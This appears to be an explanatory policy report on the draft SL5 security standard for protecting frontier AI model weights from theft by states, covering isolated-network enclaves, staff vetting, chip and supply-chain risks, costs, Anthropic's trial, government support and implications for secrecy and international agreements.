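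The group's main publication so far is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a preliminary draft. It adds requirements to a catalog of security controls that many high-security organizations already use, and focuses on requirements that companies must plan for years ahead. Contributors include Anthropic's Jason Clinton, OpenAI's security chief Dane Stuckey and Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA. According to the draft, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

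### Life on an isolated network

Under the draft standard, a developer trains and runs its most dangerous models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, "weight enclaves" hold the weights and the few programs that must read them. Each enclave occupies a single building, and hardware caps how much data can leave it. Researchers in another city can work on the wider network through encrypted links, but the weights stay in the enclave. Traffic on each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose the data.

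Only tested and signed code runs inside an enclave, and engineers can't write and run code there interactively. Experiments, including those that AI models design, run outside it on confined machines. This is a sensible compromise because many experiments don't need the weights of the most valuable models, but it is harder on researchers who fine-tune those models or study their inner workings.

The buildings follow the US government's rules for rooms where people handle classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, normally without windows. People enter one at a time through double doors and can't bring in phones or other wireless devices. Computers give off faint radio signals that a state might use to reconstruct data, so the racks in an enclave need shielding that weakens those signals by 100 decibels, which reduces their power by a factor of ten billion.

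The company assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. All employees fill in a disclosure form modeled on the one for government clearances, and the top two levels add interviews with the employee and their references. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them must be present. Staffing an area around the clock takes at least nine full-time employees. The company rescreens people at the highest level every 13 months, less often than RAND's six months, but the task force adds intensive monitoring between checks.

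### Which parts take years

Most of the delay comes from things that a company can't add later. Thiergart and colleagues list both the slow parts and the questions they could not answer:

| Part | Why it is slow | What is unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Builders have to include the shielding and barriers from the start | Whether a company can credibly certify its own sites |
| AI chips | Makers have to design in the protection before they manufacture the chip | Whether suitable chips will be available in time |
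| Staff | The company has to build its own system for vetting and monitoring | Whether private vetting can catch a state's agents |
| Links between sites | Training across several sites may need new methods | Whether any long-distance link can withstand a state |
| Incoming data | Nobody can reliably detect data designed to corrupt a model | Whether research will solve this at all |

Chips may be the hardest part for a developer to control. An SL5 chip would protect its own memory even if an attacker had taken over the rest of the server. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the server's main processor for this protection, but a 2024 research design removes that reliance. Instead of waiting for a chipmaker, developers could run only combinations of operations that they have checked for leaks, but this makes the software more complicated.

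The supply chain is a further problem. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that factories in Taiwan make and package most AI chips, and warns that a project built from existing parts could bring hidden Chinese backdoors into its data centers. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States. The draft standard therefore relies on buying from several suppliers and inspecting parts, including with X-rays. Inspections should catch counterfeits and crude tampering, but they are less likely to catch a small change made to a chip's design before production.

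Some security work takes a long time but barely disrupts researchers. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, addressed to a developer's chief information security officer, gives the toy example of laying the cables for a second network and leaving them unused. With employees' consent, a company could also record which websites they visit, to learn what would stop working on an isolated network.

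Even a prompt start may be too late for the first models that need SL5. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. The task force's target is one to two years later. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that, without a change of course, automated AI research will arrive before SL5.

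### Anthropic's trial

Anthropic has tested some of these ideas as one of its "moonshot" security projects. In May 2026 it reported that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period "when powerful AI may be developed". It also moved the deadline for the project's first phase from May 15 to September 30 because it wanted the staff for more immediate security work.

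On October 19, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved that phase. It had built a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security, and had studied the systems that would take longest to change. Most of the effort went into running real kinds of work in the prototype to measure how much productivity would fall. Anthropic also listed the controls it would need and began adding them to its live systems. It plans to run some finished models in isolated environments "in the near future".

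This is progress, but it doesn't resolve the doubt from May. Anthropic didn't say it had changed its mind about the timing, and it published no results from the productivity tests. It also chose not to develop matching physical security for the prototype, although entering the building is one of the main ways a state could get around an isolated network. The same update added physical security goals for the data centers Anthropic is building for itself. Anthropic aims to meet most of its general security goals, including these, by July 2027.

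Running finished models in isolation is the natural place to start because it needs less data and less varied software than research does. RAND's 2026 design for a highly secure data center also starts there. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the Intelligence Security Lab is also working on highly secure clusters of AI chips.

### What it would cost

Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers would take tens of billions of dollars. Developers would also have to pay their own staff and would lose time. Anthropic's hardening effort in 2026 took many engineers off their usual work and still left the company far short of SL5.

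Whether SL5 is worth adopting depends heavily on how much it would slow research, which Anthropic has measured but not published. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rivals and SL5 would slow its research by 20%. After a year it would have lost 2.4 months of its lead. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the slowdown is worth accepting only if SL5 lowers that year's chance of theft by more than 40 percentage points. If the slowdown were 5%, the threshold would be 10 points. This calculation leaves out the harm from misuse of a stolen model, which would strengthen the case for security.

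Training across several sites could be disrupted most. Enclaves can't connect to each other directly, so any data above the cap has to be carried on encrypted drives. The draft standard raises the possibility of combining the sites' results this way once a day. A training run that normally combined them every ten seconds would then do so 8,640 times less often. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible.

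A model on an isolated network can't serve customers over the internet. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could serve a model at all under SL5. The draft standard is mainly for a developer close to automating its own research. Such a developer might earn more from using its best model than from selling it. It could keep that model for internal use and sell weaker ones, but it would give up revenue that its competitors could still earn.

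**Staff.** American developers employ many researchers who aren't US citizens, some in positions that would be hard to fill. Thiergart considers government clearances too slow for the industry and doubts that engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data center. Employees with access to the most sensitive systems would also have to report foreign contacts and travel, and accept limits on where they can work afterward. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely a company can monitor them.

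*America's Superintelligence Project* treats the large number of Chinese nationals at American developers as a security problem, because China is known to pressure people through family and financial ties. The risk is real, but companies that excluded people by nationality would lose much of their talent and still miss spies like Ana Montes, an American who spied for Cuba. Thiergart would rather design new checks and employ anyone who passes them.

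Outside academics and testers who now study models from their own offices would have to visit the site with an escort who logs what they do. A few could get deeper access as embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic has committed to hosting. The company would decide who passes its vetting, which would give it power over the people who are supposed to judge it. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments can support such evaluators and protect their independence.

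### What the government could do

Private companies can't legally carry out some of this work, and they have weak reasons to pay for the rest. Nevo points out that if a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model to use in wartime, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Competition weakens the incentive further. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (*Just Security*, 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher start from a similar premise and argue that Washington should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

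Nevo sets out a program of two to three years, which the White House would coordinate:

- The NSA and other agencies would help developers find flaws in their software, which can run to billions of lines of code. The Pentagon's research agency would fund ways to rewrite insecure parts and prove that critical code works as intended.
- The government would share some of its technology against tampering, map the supply chain for AI hardware and perhaps keep a reserve of critical parts.
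- Agencies would design faster background checks for AI staff. Congress might have to change employment law, as it has for nuclear plants.
- The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, break-ins and employees' logins.
- The Defense or Energy Department would build small pilot sites for finished models, followed by full data centers that the government owns and runs with private partners.

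The quarterly attacks are probably the best value on the list, because they would cost far less than new buildings and would show whether a team using a state's methods can reach the weights. The pilot sites would also be useful early, since a developer could move a model there if it turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

On December 8, 2026, the NSA said it was working with developers against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people", as Lotz (2026) reported in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. The agency didn't say what help it gives.

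Government involvement can also create weaknesses. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that such partnerships spread sensitive data across more organizations, some less secure than others.

### Is it possible, and should progress wait for it?

Some security practitioners think that nobody can protect a file in daily use for years against an operation that a state makes its top priority. They also expect companies to find real isolation unbearable, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. The record of isolated networks gives the first claim some support, as CSIS notes that even the closed networks for classified nuclear weapons systems are not immune to cyberattack. The prediction about companies is also plausible, since the draft standard already lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings.

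Security that sometimes fails can still be worth having. Even a leading state can mount only a handful of top-priority operations. If SL5 stopped half of those and all lower-priority ones, a state would have to use one of its few top-priority operations for an even chance of stealing a model's weights, and might have to do so again for the next model.

A more common view is that SL5 is attainable, but only with government help. Thiergart places the point where companies start to need that help between SL4 and SL5. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that companies will need advice from their countries' intelligence agencies even at the upper end of SL4. The evidence favors the view that government help is necessary, at least for vetting staff and testing defenses. A company can't search intelligence files for a job applicant's links to a foreign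 service, and it can't legally obtain the methods a state would use against it. The evidence that companies need help is weaker for isolated networks, which Anthropic has started to build by itself.

Harjas and others would go further and make security against states a condition of continued development. On the task force's schedule, this would halt frontier development for one to three years while Chinese developers carried on. A narrower rule would be less disruptive. For example, a government could let companies keep selling their current models but require them to run fully automated AI research only on an isolated network. That would protect the models that states most want and give companies a strong reason to finish the security work early. Thiergart suggests even milder measures, such as cheaper power or exemptions from building rules for companies that reach SL4 or SL5.

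### Would success make other dangers worse?

A developer that could keep its weights from every state could also keep a lot from the public. Events in 2026 show how that might happen. Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked them to pause that work, partly because it feared China would steal it. This stayed secret for months. The NSA denies that it is slowing down technology.

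The NSA warned the public on December 2. Faisal notes that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, so each month without a warning gave them more material that better encryption might have protected. The officials had a reasonable motive, since an early warning could have shown China where to look. Still, a few companies and agencies chose to delay the warning on behalf of everyone who relies on encryption.

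This secret concerned research rather than weights. A company can secure a model's weights and still publish what the model can do, how it behaved in tests and what went wrong. But SL5 would make it easier to withhold this information, because fewer people would know about the model and each would have signed strict agreements. Embedded evaluators with a right to publish, and laws that protect whistleblowers, would therefore matter more at an SL5 developer than they do now.

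Strong security may also concentrate power, since whoever controls the site controls a model that nobody else can copy. Weak security is a poor remedy because it benefits spies and criminals rather than the public. The same security controls could restrain a company's leaders, for instance if certain uses of the model needed approval from someone they can't dismiss. The government-owned data centers that Nevo proposes would need a similar check on the government.

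The effect on a race between countries is harder to predict. A lead that nobody can steal is worth more, so each side has more reason to pursue it, but it also gives a developer time it could use for caution. Thiergart also expects the temptation to sabotage a rival to grow steeply once AI starts to automate AI research. A state that can't steal a model may try to sabotage it instead, and the draft standard covers sabotage as well as theft. CSIS thinks that closer ties between developers and the government might deter some attackers but make any attack more likely to escalate.

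### Agreements between states

Secure weights would also make it easier for countries to agree to slow down. Suppose the United States and China agreed to train no model beyond a certain level for two years. A government that expected to steal its rival's models could sign, save the cost of training and lose nothing. If a third country stole the best existing model and kept improving it, both signatories would have reason to abandon the deal, because holding back could let that country take the lead.

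An agreement would also need inspections, which SL5 makes harder. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that American companies notify their government of large data centers and training runs, and that auditors receive detailed but anonymized reports on how the largest centers are used. Such reports could show another country, without exposing any weights, that no secret training run was under way. The paper also considers inspections to check that nobody has tampered with the chips. SL5 is designed to keep people such as foreign inspectors away from the racks, so governments would have to agree on escorts, instruments and limits on what inspectors may see. Builders would need to know those terms early, because a sealed and shielded building is hard to alter once finished.
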